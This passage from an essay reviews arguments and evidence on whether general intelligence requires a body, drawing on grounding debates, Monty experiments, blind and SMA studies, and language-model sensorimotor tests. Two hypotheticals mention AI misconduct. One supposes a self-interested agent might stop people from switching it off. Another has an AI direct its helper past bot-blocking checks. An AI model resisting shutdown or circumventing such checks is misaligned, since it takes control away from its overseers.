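Harnad's own solution requires less than a whole body. Stored sensory images let a system tell two horses apart. By learning which features of those images separate horses from mules and donkeys, it can attach the name *horse* to the right animals. It can then learn many other words from descriptions. For example, a system that knows *horse* and *stripes* from experience can learn *zebra* as a horse with stripes, without ever seeing one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) argues more generally that the endless chain of definitions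 stops once enough of the defining words are connected to the world.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He suggested neural networks as part of the solution, because they can learn features from sensory input. Applying his argument to a neural network that learns from text therefore requires further justification.

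Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the link between an expression and what the speaker wants to achieve with it. In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the words *bear* and *stick* with actual bears and sticks.

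The octopus has heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has been trained on survival guides, zoology and accounts of bear attacks, and can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form would still fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This prediction is hard to refute, because any test the system passes might not have been sensitive enough. They could also argue that giving good advice is not the same as understanding. But a system that solved problems across the whole human range would be generally intelligent by most definitions, whether or not it understood its words.

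In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers challenges the argument that thought requires the senses. He describes a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses, including bodily ones, or any mental images. It might start with simple arithmetic and eventually prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, which Chalmers takes as a reason to think it possible unless something rules it out, such as a discovery that all thought consists partly of sensory experience. He finds good evidence that some concepts, such as *red*, are partly sensory, but not that all of them are.

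A pure thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *dancing*, and it could not think about water or Barack Obama in particular. Language would fill many of these gaps. Once the thinker read that Obama was president of the United States, it could start to think about him, because a chain of speakers would link the name back to him. People think about Aristotle in much the same way. If Chalmers is right, text already connects symbols to the world, and the second premise is false.

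Chalmers's argument concerns what is possible, so at most it refutes an in-principle requirement. He thinks that a human born without any working senses would very likely never become able to think, at least with present medicine. He does not explain how a pure thinker might come to exist or how much it would cost to build one.

The most radical version of the argument from meaning doesn't support the claim that intelligence needs a body either. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that on Searle's view cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", since they would only bring more symbols into the room. If Searle's argument counts against language models, it counts equally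 against a robot run by a computer.

### The argument from how concepts form

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand abstract things in terms of physical ones. They called this conceptual metaphor. Prices rise and fall, for instance, because children see the level go up whenever someone pours more water into a glass or adds blocks to a pile. If abstract thought develops this way, it may need a body:

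1. People form their first concepts by moving, perceiving and handling things.
2. They build abstract concepts out of these physical ones.
3. Concepts acquired in any other way would not work well in new situations.
4. So a system needs bodily experience to think well about abstract things.

The second premise is probably too broad. According to Chalmers, recent research suggests that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that mathematics relies mainly on the non-sensory kind. The third premise claims more than the evidence from metaphor supports, because that evidence concerns people. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading advocate of the view that human concepts are sensory, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind. Metaphors also appear in language. Newspapers describe prices as climbing, peaking and tumbling, so a reader could learn how height corresponds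 to quantity without seeing the level rise as a glass fills.

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, gives a more detailed account of what movement contributes. His Thousand Brains theory starts from cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat throughout the cortex. In the podcast by Burger, Ahmad and Fusi, *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, Subutai Ahmad of Numenta says there are roughly 100,000 columns and describes each as a complete system for sensing and acting, with its own model of the world. A column receives input from only a tiny patch of the body, such as one fingertip. It learns what a mug is like by recording what it senses at each place on the mug as the finger moves. The columns then vote on what the object is. Hawkins proposes that the brain stores all concepts, including society and mathematics, in the same way, as features at locations.

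*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a software version called Monty, which its developers consider a simple first generation. Monty keeps many hypotheses at once. Each consists of an object, a rotation R and a location x on that object. When the sensor moves by v, Monty updates the location:

x ← x + R⁻¹v.

Suppose Monty is testing the hypothesis that a mug has tipped over to the right. The rim would then point right, so moving the sensor 3 centimetres to the right should bring it 3 centimetres closer to the rim. The hypothesis gains support if the sensor detects a rim where the stored model has one, and loses support if it detects a flat surface there.

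Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects, after it had learned each one from 14 angles:

| Test condition | Objects recognised | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations used in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
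| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty also learned quickly. It recognised 88% of objects from new angles after eight views of each. A vision transformer, which processes a whole image at once, did much worse when trained from random weights. One pretrained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming the objects but not at judging their rotation. When the systems learned one object at a time, Monty remembered nearly everything it had learned, while the pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects.

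These are good results for a small system, but they provide little evidence about physical bodies, since Monty moved only in a simulator. They also do not isolate the effect of movement. Monty's designers built in a three-dimensional coordinate system, and the simulator supplied its sensor's position. In the comparison with the transformers, the sensor could turn but not travel around the object. In a separate test, Leadholm and colleagues let Monty choose movements that would distinguish its two best hypotheses, for instance by checking where a mug's handle should be. This raised accuracy only from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28, although Monty was already exploring surfaces efficiently. Monty resists forgetting because it stores each object separately, but this also makes recognition slower with every object it learns. Nobody has shown that a system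 like this can learn mathematics.

Animal experiments give clearer evidence that acting matters. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 study of pairs of kittens on a carousel. In each pair, one kitten controlled the movement while the other rode along and saw much the same things. Only the active kittens developed normal vision. Both kittens had bodies, so the difference came from the loop of sensing and acting. But the experiment tested how cats learn to use their eyes, and a machine that learns differently may not need the same experience.

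### House cats and problems on paper

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts but struggled to perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent. Perceiving a room feels easy only because so much of the brain is devoted to it.

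Kadambi and colleagues give the example of a picture of about a dozen dots placed on a person's joints. People immediately recognise a human figure, but Google's Gemini 2.0 described a constellation. Later versions did better with upright figures, but in October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o still failed to recognise the figure when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models. The quick progress on upright figures suggests that at least part of the problem was training rather than the lack of a body.

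Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in July 2026 by comparing robots with house cats. The reasoning behind the comparison is roughly this:

1. A cat copes with unfamiliar physical situations, such as a shelf it has never jumped onto.
2. AI systems that excel at language and mathematics cannot do the same with a robot's body.
3. What they lack is a world model, which would let them predict the results of their actions.
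4. General intelligence requires such a model.
5. Text alone does not contain enough information to learn one.
6. So a system trained only on text will not reach general intelligence.

The conclusion is about text, so it doesn't settle whether a system could learn a world model from video. Tan and Jaiswal think AGI needs a body, but they note that LeCun's work on world models hardly mentions one as a requirement. Cats are also not generally intelligent by human standards, so the comparison can show at most that physical competence is one part of general intelligence.

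Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, has pointed out that many problems can be solved on paper. A mathematician does not need a cat's balance to prove a theorem, and the AI proofs of 2026 show that a machine does not either. Moravec's paradox also supports Wilson's point. If reasoning depended on physical skill, machines should have acquired that skill first, but they became good at mathematics while still physically clumsy. They did, however, learn much of that mathematics from people who had bodies.

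Written problems are only part of what people handle, and someone usually has to formulate them first. An engineer can calculate on paper whether a cracked bridge will hold, but only after somebody has noticed the crack, decided that it matters and measured it. A system that can work only from written descriptions depends on others to choose what goes into them.

### Whether physical skill counts

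Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "general". Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves out motor skill, so a machine that moves clumsily could meet it. Tan and Jaiswal require human-level learning and reasoning "across diverse tasks and in a broad range of environments", by which they mean those of the human world. Under that definition, a system that can't cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen is not general.

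Tan and Jaiswal argue against dismissing cooking as a matter for robotics, because the same reasoning could also exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract planning. Early AI research took roughly that approach and left out much of what makes real problems hard.

Their best argument is about planning. A route through a building is feasible only if the traveller fits under the ceilings and the floors can bear its weight, so a child-sized robot and one the size of a truck need different plans. Language leaves out most such conditions, and nobody could list them all. Even "pork belly can be eaten" is true only if someone has cooked it and the eater has no allergy or religious objection.

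A planner can account for the height of a ceiling without having a body of its own, because someone can tell it the height. But nobody can foresee everything that will matter, so the planner needs a way to check its assumptions and correct its plan. This is a strong argument for a loop of sensing and acting, which could run through cameras or people who answer questions.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that most discerning researchers would not be fully convinced by any AI system until it had successfully operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. They may be right, because the real world produces surprises that no test designer would think of. But their claim is about evidence, and a system could have general intelligence before it convinced anyone.

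Spiegel's *AGI is Not Multimodal* (2025) makes a related argument against models that combine text, images and sound. It argues that joining separate networks for each kind of data is "sure to fail in the near term" to produce human-level AGI, which Spiegel takes to include sensorimotor reasoning, motion planning and social coordination. He would start with interaction with an environment and let the handling of particular senses emerge from it. If the definition of AGI includes physical skills, a system has to master them. Social coordination is a better test of whether a body matters beyond physical tasks, and people manage a good deal of it by letter and telephone. The phrase "in the near term" also limits the claim to what is practical rather than what is possible.

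### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding, meaning contact with something outside its own symbols, but deny that the contact must be physical. They compare five well-known definitions of intelligence and extract four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction require grounding, but none requires a body.

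Motivation requires an agent to prefer some situations to others, and Ma and Narayanan think that symbols alone cannot supply a preference. But a chess program prefers checkmate because the rules define it as winning, and a chess position stands for nothing outside the game. Ma and Narayanan themselves use chess and Go as examples of learning without a body. If grounding means a link to an external reality, chess and Go programs learn without it. If a consistent set of rules is enough, almost any digital environment meets the requirement, which makes it a weak one.

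Some arguments for embodiment hold that learning about cause and effect requires interaction, because an agent has to change something and observe the result. Acting helps separate causes from coincidences. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing it down by hand does not bring rain. However, a reader can learn this from a book, and astronomers worked out what makes stars shine without touching one. Interaction may therefore be the best way to learn about causes, but not the only way.

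Learning from experience needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a method for getting more of the good ones. Reinforcement learning provides both and works in digital environments, so neither this kind of learning nor prediction needs a body.

The larger difficulty is that a system can have all four properties to a small degree without being generally intelligent. A program in a small maze could aim for the exit, predict what it will meet round the next corner, discover which lever opens a door and improve with practice. Ma and Narayanan's argument shows that some intelligence needs no body, but not that a digital environment can teach everything a generally intelligent system has to know.

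In a thought experiment, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that uses the internet, writes its own tools and keeps files as its memory. A human helper carries out its instructions, such as transferring money and getting past checks designed to block bots, but contributes no ideas. The model has to earn a certain sum of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, process data or build small programs, then compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. Ma and Narayanan believe an ideal version of this agent could complete any task that its helper could.

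The example is convincing for online work, where the helper mostly supplies a legal identity, but less so for repairing a leaking tap. The agent can write "tighten the nut until it is firm", but the helper has to judge by feel how firm is firm enough. The helper therefore supplies the skill in question, even without contributing any ideas. So the experiment shows how much an agent without a body could do by using another person's body.

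It also assumes that computing power and energy cost almost nothing, so it cannot show whether a body is a practical requirement. Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, and they accept that bodily experience may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition. They maintain only that a system could be intelligent without that intuition, which returns the argument to whether physical skill counts as part of intelligence.

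### Hunger and other internal needs

The case for internal needs is a separate argument, because a robot with excellent hands could still lack such needs. In *Neuron* in April 2026, Kadambi and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argued that information about the body is unlike information about the outside world. A room can be hot or cold, but an animal dies if its blood temperature moves far from normal, so the brain has to control such quantities as well as record them. In their view, these bodily signals also give things their value and affect what people remember, which makes the signals part of thinking rather than an extra sense.

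The strongest form of the argument is that a system with nothing at stake has no reason of its own to care whether it is right. McNulty (2026) reports in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that the researchers expect internal states to make AI systems more likely to withhold an answer or look for more information when they are unsure.

A few lines of code can reproduce the basic mechanism. Give an agent an energy level E with a target of 10, and reward it for getting closer to the target:

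reward = |10 − E before| − |10 − E after|.

If an agent is rewarded for moving its energy level closer to 10, a meal worth 3 units earns 6 − 3 = 3 when the level is 4, but 1 − 2 = −1 when it is 9. The meal's value depends on the agent's own state, even though the agent has no physical body. Kadambi and colleagues propose tests of this kind, in which a model has to rest or find food even when that conflicts with its assigned task. According to McNulty, they do not think AI has to copy human biology. They want AI to have a function that bodies perform, which software might also perform.

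General intelligence probably does not need this function. Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is one example of a hard, long-term goal in a changing world, and that another similarly hard goal could drive intelligence just as well. Developers already give AI systems goals, and nothing suggests that the systems that produced the 2026 proofs felt anything like hunger. Penalties for wrong answers could also teach a system when to admit uncertainty.

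Kadambi and colleagues hope that internal needs would also make AI safer, because concern for their own survival restrains living things. But the experiments they cite suggest that such needs are not enough, since artificial agents helped each other only when one agent's internal state depended on the other's. An agent that looked after only its own energy supply would have no reason to be considerate and might have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

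## Evidence from people with limited senses or movement, and from text-trained models

Studying people with limited senses or movement lets researchers test claims about the body's role in intelligence that thought experiments cannot settle. For example, people who have never seen should not understand colour if understanding it requires sight, and children who have hardly ever moved should reason badly if learning to reason requires movement.

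As with machines, one clear counterexample is stronger evidence than many failures, because failures can have other causes. A child with weak muscles may do badly because the disease also affects the brain, or because the test required pointing. Nobody has studied a person who never had any senses or movement. Helen Keller, for example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and graduated from university, but she could still feel and move.

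### Kittens on a carousel

With animals, researchers can take away active movement and leave vision intact. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this in their 1963 carousel experiment with ten pairs of kittens, which they kept in the dark for most of the day. Each pair spent three hours a day in a striped cylinder, where the active kitten walked in a harness and a system of bars moved the passive kitten's basket in the same way.

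After about 30 hours in the apparatus, the kittens were tested on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below it on one side and far below it on the other. Each kitten stepped down from a central bridge 12 times. The active kittens chose the shallow side every time, while the passive ones chose it about half the time. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally.

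Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up in which kittens used one eye while they walked and the other while the apparatus carried them. The kittens later avoided the drop when they looked with the eye they had used while walking, but failed to avoid it with the other. Since the same kitten could pass or fail depending on which eye it used, being carried had not simply made the kittens timid or unwilling to move.

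Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. In a later version, some of the passive kittens could watch toy cars racing round a track, and others could start their own cart by lifting their heads. Neither group could walk, but both learned to avoid the drop, unlike passive kittens with nothing to hold their attention. Perhaps the original passive kittens had just stopped paying attention. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another objection, that they may have seen depth well but not yet learned which movements should follow from it. In that case, the experiment supports the much less surprising conclusion that an animal has to walk to connect seeing with walking.

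Held's experiments on people also suggest that practice has to match the skill. Volunteers wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. They learned to correct for the shift when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair, or even when they steered the wheelchair themselves. Some later studies found that people could adapt without moving, so the evidence here is mixed too. All these experiments tested how sight guides movement, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning needs a body.

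### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke is often credited with the idea that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow but never really understand colour. Colour is a good test because people can perceive it only by sight. Blind people can learn about size and shape by touch, as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out. In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that physical objects have colours and that people can perceive them only with their eyes.

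*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people who were blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour, though they also differed somewhat on size. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both blind and sighted participants judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

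The disagreement about colour suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted people find an animal's colour easier to describe than its shape or texture, so blind people relying on descriptions should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, blind participants judged that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

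The same group later studied what people understand about why objects have the colours they do. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to know an object's usual colour, but they understood equally well that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). In the same year, Armin Saysani and colleagues found that blind people place colour words on scales such as cold to hot much as sighted people do.

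Blind people may use their knowledge of colour less than sighted people do. In an older experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge of objects and animals but differ in the details, especially for animals.

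These results refute the claim that a person must see to reason about colour. They don't show that someone could do so without a body, because blind people walk, handle objects and talk to people who can see. Their brains may also adapt. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which sighted people use for vision, responds to language and may give them extra capacity for it.

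Evolution also complicates the comparison between blind people and neural networks. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differ in which birds they consider similar, but that blind people's brains still have areas specialised for living things. A blind child may inherit a brain organised partly by the needs of sighted ancestors. A neural network that starts from random weights has no such inheritance, although its developers can build some structure into it.

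### Children who have hardly ever moved

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles but leaves the senses intact. In type 1, one of the most severe forms, weakness begins within six months of birth, and without treatment children never sit unaided. Most cannot speak clearly either.

Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 such children aged 3 to 11. All had taken a standard test in which a child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. The children could not point, so the examiner pointed to each option in turn and they signalled yes or no with their eyes, eyebrows or voice. Their median IQ was 120, compared with an average of 100. The ten children who had never been able to hold up their heads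 had the same median as the other twelve. Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test, and their median score was exactly average.

These results may overstate how well children with SMA do in general. The clinic had seen 74 children with the disease, and the study excluded those who were in respiratory failure, had certain other conditions, could not signal yes and no, or had incomplete records. The IQ test covered only visual puzzles. But a few clear cases are enough to refute a claim that something is required, and these children reasoned well despite having moved very little since early infancy.

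*Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviewed nine studies of various types of SMA. Performance was normal in three studies, above average in some respects in three, and below average in three. One experiment tested whether toddlers need to walk to keep track of places. Twelve two-year-olds with type 2 SMA, who can sit but not walk, saw a toy go into one of three cups before the table turned halfway round. They did as well as healthy children at finding the toy.

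An experiment with 12 children with type 1 had a less favourable result. The children chose matching pairs on a screen by looking at them. They matched identical pictures as well as healthy children did, but were worse at matching objects with their colours, capital letters with small ones, and numerals with number words. Some may not have been used to the eye tracker, and matching letters and numerals also depends on having been taught them.

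The best recent evidence that movement helps comes from children who have received the new drugs for SMA. *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 32 treated children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months. Their median scores were 85 for thinking and 80 for language, on scales where the average is 100. Children with better control of their hands scored higher for thinking (a correlation of 0.65), even after adjusting for overall strength. Overall strength had no clear relationship with thinking.

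Handling objects may therefore help toddlers learn to think. But some items in the thinking test require a child to reach for or handle something, and thinking and handling objects also rely on overlapping brain circuits. A more severe form of the disease might harm both abilities. The lower scores don't contradict the median IQ of 120, because the two studies used different tests on children of different ages.

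The children in these studies could all see, hear and feel, and could usually choose where to look. When a child looked at a toy and a parent fetched it, the child's action changed what happened next. This is a loop of sensing and acting, even though another person did most of the moving. The studies are therefore good evidence that intelligence can develop without walking or skilled hands, but weak evidence that it can develop without interaction.

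### Losing movement as an adult

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Most can still blink and move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, had such a stroke in 1995. He then composed a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking his left eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted.

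Bauby's book shows that a person can go on thinking, remembering and planning with almost no movement. His case is a weaker test than SMA because he had already spent more than 40 years walking, eating and handling things. If people build abstract concepts from physical experience, he had already built his. Similarly, the amnesic patient H.M. kept his intelligence after losing the ability to form lasting memories of new facts and events, though that ability may have helped him acquire it.

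### Maps and colours from text

Language models offer a more extreme test, because some have learned from text alone. The earliest evidence that text contains the structure of things people perceive came from simple statistics. Suppose that in some text, *red* appears 40 times near *fire* and 10 times near *leaf*, *orange* appears 30 and 10 times, and *green* appears 5 and 60 times. *Fire* then accounts for 80% of these appearances for *red*, 75% for *orange* and 8% for *green*. A program that compares these percentages will place red closer to orange than to green, without any information about light.

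In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the internal vectors for colour words in text-trained models partly matched the way people perceive similarities between colours. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported something similar for geography in Llama 2, a model that had learned only from text. They took the activations h that the model produced for the names of places and looked for numbers w and b such that

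latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

with a similar formula for longitude. They fitted the formulas on some places and tested them on others, whose positions they predicted well. The positions must have been present in the activations in a simple form, since the formula can only add up weighted numbers.

These older experiments show that a model can recover relations between colours or places from text, but not that it can do everything a person can with the same knowledge, such as spotting a ripe tomato or finding the way home.

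### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by people and models for about 4,442 words, to find out which parts of a concept are best conveyed by text. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven did not refer directly to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how strongly people experience a thing by smell, and five concerned movement, such as how much a thing involves the hands or feet.

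GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini from text and images. All four date from 2023 and are now old. For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no such shortfall:

| Type of feature | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
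| Not sensory or motor (7 features) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5 features) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The models' ratings matched people's least closely for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people write less about how they move, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. GPT-4's ratings of how much a word involves the hands still correlated with people's at 0.66, compared with 0.93 for its ratings of how pleasant a word is.

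Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision. How closely a feature related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in these gains, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies had published few details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text, did about as well as GPT-4, so training on images cannot be the only way to reach that level.

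The ratings also measure something narrower than understanding. Xu and colleagues first asked how strongly the models experienced things through the senses, but the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly humans experience them instead. A good or bad score on this survey doesn't show whether a model can work out how to use a hammer or plan a swing.

### Newer tests

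In March 2026, Wu, Conde and colleagues showed in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that extra training can close much of this gap. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of word similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

A version trained on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English words and on ratings of movement, neither of which its training had covered. The correlation for movement rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The model may already have contained related information that its ratings did not reflect. But a version trained on the same kind of knowledge as questions and answers improved very little, so the models had partly learned how to do a particular task. The training data also consisted of reports by people with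 bodies.

In *The Grounding Gap*, published in May, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a larger difference when models gave open-ended answers. They had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words, such as *justice*. They sorted the answers into four groups (the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and associations with other words) and compared how often each group came up for each word.

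No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better. When the researchers instead asked for ratings on 14 named features, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people, although ratings of the senses remained weak. The models could identify the role of feelings and the senses when asked about them, but did not mention them unprompted as people did.

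Part of this difference comes from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, since Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without it were somewhat closer to people. Models that accept images still differed from people. This need not be a weakness, because a judge who thinks of *justice* mainly through other words may still decide a case well. These studies measure how humanlike a model's concepts are, not how intelligently it can use them.

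### One child's video

Children learn words while looking at things, and from far less language than a language model gets. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from the experience of one child, known as S, who wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The data included 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours in that period, and about 37,500 transcribed utterances.

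The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a vector. It gave every pair of a frame and an utterance a score s, which was high if their vectors pointed in similar directions. The softmax function turned the scores into probabilities, as in a language model, and the network learned to give the highest scores to frames and utterances that had occurred together.

Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the utterance paired with it scores 2 while one about a cat scores 0. The probability of picking the right utterance is then e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and training pushes it closer to 1. Since the word *ball* comes up in many scenes, the network gradually learns what those scenes have in common.

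In the main test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 66.7%. The network trained on the child's video scored only about 35% on pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked unlike the video.

The result shows that a network with no body of its own and no built-in knowledge for learning words can use general learning methods to connect some words to things. But those words were mostly names of visible objects, and learning them is a small part of learning a language. The network also received written transcripts, so it did not have to pick words out of speech.

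The data came mainly from one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much data, from three children, and found that networks could learn words from each child's recordings. Learning from such material remains difficult because parents often talk about things that are out of view. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, June 2026) tried to address this by making a network look for objects first, but improved on the 2024 network by only 2.6 percentage points in a similar test.

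The network resembles Held and Hein's passive kittens because it received the child's view but did not control where he looked. It still benefited from his choices. When S turned his head towards a ball, walked up to it or picked it up, he brought it into the middle of the picture, often while a parent was talking about it. A camera fixed to the wall would have recorded the same words with much less helpful pictures.

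### The bodies behind the text

Language models learn from sentences written by people who had tasted lemons and carried heavy boxes. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) describes language as a source of grounding because it records people's bodily relations to the world. A language model therefore gets embodied experience at second hand, much as a blind person learns about colour from people who can see.

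A blind person can learn a great deal about colour, but a community in which nobody had ever seen would have no colour words to pass on. Similarly, text-trained models show that a system without a body can acquire much of what people learned through theirs, but not whether that knowledge could have arisen if nobody had ever had a body.

The first of these matters more to someone building a machine, because the text already exists. However, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, and they consider this an inefficient way to acquire knowledge that people get partly through their senses. So even if a body isn't strictly necessary, it might greatly reduce the amount of data a machine needs.

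Training on more text also cannot supply details that nobody has written down, such as how hard each finger pulls from moment to moment when someone ties a shoelace. The weak match for movement in Xu and colleagues' ratings is what one would expect if text leaves out much of this detail. A machine that needs it has to get it from some other record of movement or from its own movement.

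## Whether acting in the world can replace loops inside the network

A network that controls a body can learn from the data its movements produce. The movements also create a feedback loop through the world, even if the network has no internal loops, because each action changes what the network senses next.

Let s be the state of the world, o what an agent senses and a what it does. At each step t,

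o(t) = g(s(t)), a(t) = π(o(t)), s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t)),

where g stands for the sensors, π for the controller and F for the way the world responds. Engineers call π a policy. If π is a feedforward network, it keeps nothing from one step to the next. But substituting the first two equations into the third gives

s(t+1) = F(s(t), π(g(s(t)))),

which has the form of a recurrent network, because each state depends on the one before. The memory lies in s, and s includes the position of the agent's own body.

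An agent's position depends on its earlier movements, so a controller without memory can behave as if it had some. *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?* (Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo, 2005) describes a simulated agent that used such a controller to tell objects apart and cope with reversed sensory signals. The agent's recent interactions with its surroundings took the place of the internal state that both tasks seem to require.

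### A chalk mark in a maze

Suppose an arrow at the entrance to a maze points left or right. A corridor of identical squares leads to a junction, where the agent has to turn the way the arrow pointed. The junction looks the same either way, so a feedforward controller turns left there with the same probability p after both arrows. It succeeds with probability p after a left arrow and 1 − p after a right arrow. If the arrows are equally common, its average success rate is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is.

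Now give the agent some chalk and let it mark the square ahead:

| What the agent sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Left arrow at the entrance | Chalks the next square and moves on |
| Right arrow at the entrance | Moves on |
| Chalked square in the corridor | Chalks the next square and moves on |
| Clean square in the corridor | Moves on |
| Chalked junction | Turns left |
| Clean junction | Turns right |

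None of these rules refers to the past, yet the agent always turns the correct way, however long the corridor is. The chalk carries one bit forward from square to square, much as a recurrent neuron would carry it from step to step. Without chalk, the agent could store the bit in its position by walking along the left wall after a left arrow and along the right wall after a right arrow. The chalk method needs a clean maze, because marks from an earlier run could send the agent the wrong way.

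A Turing machine also combines a small controller with marks outside it. Alan Turing modeled it in 1936 on a person calculating with pencil and squared paper. The controller has a few internal states, but Turing pointed out that the person could write a note about what to do next, leave, and resume later. The internal state can therefore be kept on the paper too, so the controller needs only a fixed rule for reading and writing. Like a language model that rereads its own text, a controller without internal loops can then carry out any computation, given enough time and writable space.

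### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT built mobile robots that relied on sensing the world instead of on an internal map. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

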